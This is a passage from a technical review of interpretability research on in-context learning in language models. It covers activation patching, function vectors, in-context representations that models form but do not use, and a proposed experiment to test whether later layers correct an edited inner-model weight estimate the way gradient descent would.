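To test this, they gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 demonstrations of relations such as country to capital. Accuracy was 66.0% with proper demonstrations, compared with a baseline of 40.0%. They then copied activations from runs with proper demonstrations into runs with corrupted ones, at layer 30 of 32. Copying 73 of the 4,096 dimensions raised accuracy to 60.5%, which is 78.8% of the possible improvement. Copying the other 4,023 dimensions left it at 40.0%.

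Exchanging the activations in the subspace could also switch the model from one relation to another. The exchange produced the answer for the new relation 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for one taken from an unrelated task.

So a small subspace has a large causal effect, but it may carry the answer rather than the task. Layer 30 is close to the output, and the copied activations came from a run with the same query, so the model might already have found the answer by then. The exchange of relations has the same problem. Hendel and colleagues avoided it by extracting their vectors from a middle layer, using an unrelated query. Neither experiment shows that the model estimates the coordinates $\beta$ by ridge regression or gradient descent.

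### Representations the model does not use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable in a context if it helps cause the model's response there, and inert if it does not. They placed unrelated words at random on a grid or a line and gave models long sequences in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. In three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, the activations for the words came to reflect their positions on the grid or line, which the models could not have learned in pretraining.

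The models reliably continued the sequence when their own reply began with it. They did much worse when the sequence was in the user's message and they had to reply with a valid next word, although their activations reflected the layout at least as well. They also struggled to learn a rule such as "answer with the word two rows down" from up to ten examples, getting about 40% right on a grid of 16 words. Some models got more than 75% right when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not too hard. Reasoning models that write out intermediate steps had some success on the task but were not reliable.

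Because the layouts were new, this is evidence against the idea that language models only retrieve what they already know. But it also means finding an inner model's weights in a language model's activations would not be enough to support the procedure claim.

### Retrieving a task or fitting an inner model

The results are consistent with two interpretations. In the first, the demonstrations help the model retrieve a task it knows from pretraining. Function vectors favour this interpretation, because one averaged vector can start a task in an unrelated sentence. In the second, the model fits an inner model to features that earlier layers compute. Error correction in the addition task and the lack of a single vector for sorting items into categories both match this interpretation well.

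With rich enough features, fitting an inner model is hard to distinguish from retrieving a task. Suppose earlier layers compute the answer to each of 30 familiar tasks and supply these answers as features. An inner model that gives one feature a weight of 1 and the others 0 has in effect retrieved a task. Even adding $k$ could be a choice among 30 known rules. A useful test therefore needs a rule that the model can't have stored, such as random weights on features that researchers can identify inside the model.

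The deciding experiment would be an intervention of the kind causal abstraction requires: change the inner model's weight estimate partway through the network, leave the demonstrations in place, and check whether later layers correct the new estimate as gradient descent would. Suppose the prompt contains one demonstration, with features $(1,0)$ and answer 2, and the learning rate is 0.5 on half the squared error. If researchers set the estimate to $(4,4)$, the error on the demonstration is 2, so the next step should change the estimate to $(3,4)$, and the one after that to $(2.5,4)$. The first weight moves towards 2, while the second stays at 4 because its feature is 0 in the demonstration.

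If the model had already finished learning and the later layers only applied the rule, the estimate would stay at $(4,4)$. If the model did not use the edited activations, its answers would not change. A partial return towards 2 would not establish gradient descent, because a model could also produce this by averaging the edited estimate with a new one computed from the demonstration. Researchers would have to make edits of different sizes in several layers and check that the remaining error shrinks at each step by the amount the update rule predicts. Other rates of correction would suggest GD++ or Newton's method.

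No published experiment appears to have tested whether the later layers of a pretrained language model correct an altered inner model against the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues came close when they inserted a vector for one task and left the demonstrations of another in the prompt. The answers mostly followed the inserted vector, which suggests that the later layers were not correcting it. But a discrete answer, such as a capital letter, can't reveal a small correction. They also changed only the last position, whereas in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, changing the inner model also means changing the leftover errors at every demonstration.

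Hu and colleagues edited something closer to an inner parameter, since their vectors made the model add a chosen number. But they inserted these vectors into prompts without demonstrations, so the later layers had no errors to correct. The method Zhou and colleagues used for verb bias can set a continuous quantity to a chosen value, so the main obstacle is finding a weight estimate in a pretrained model, if one exists.
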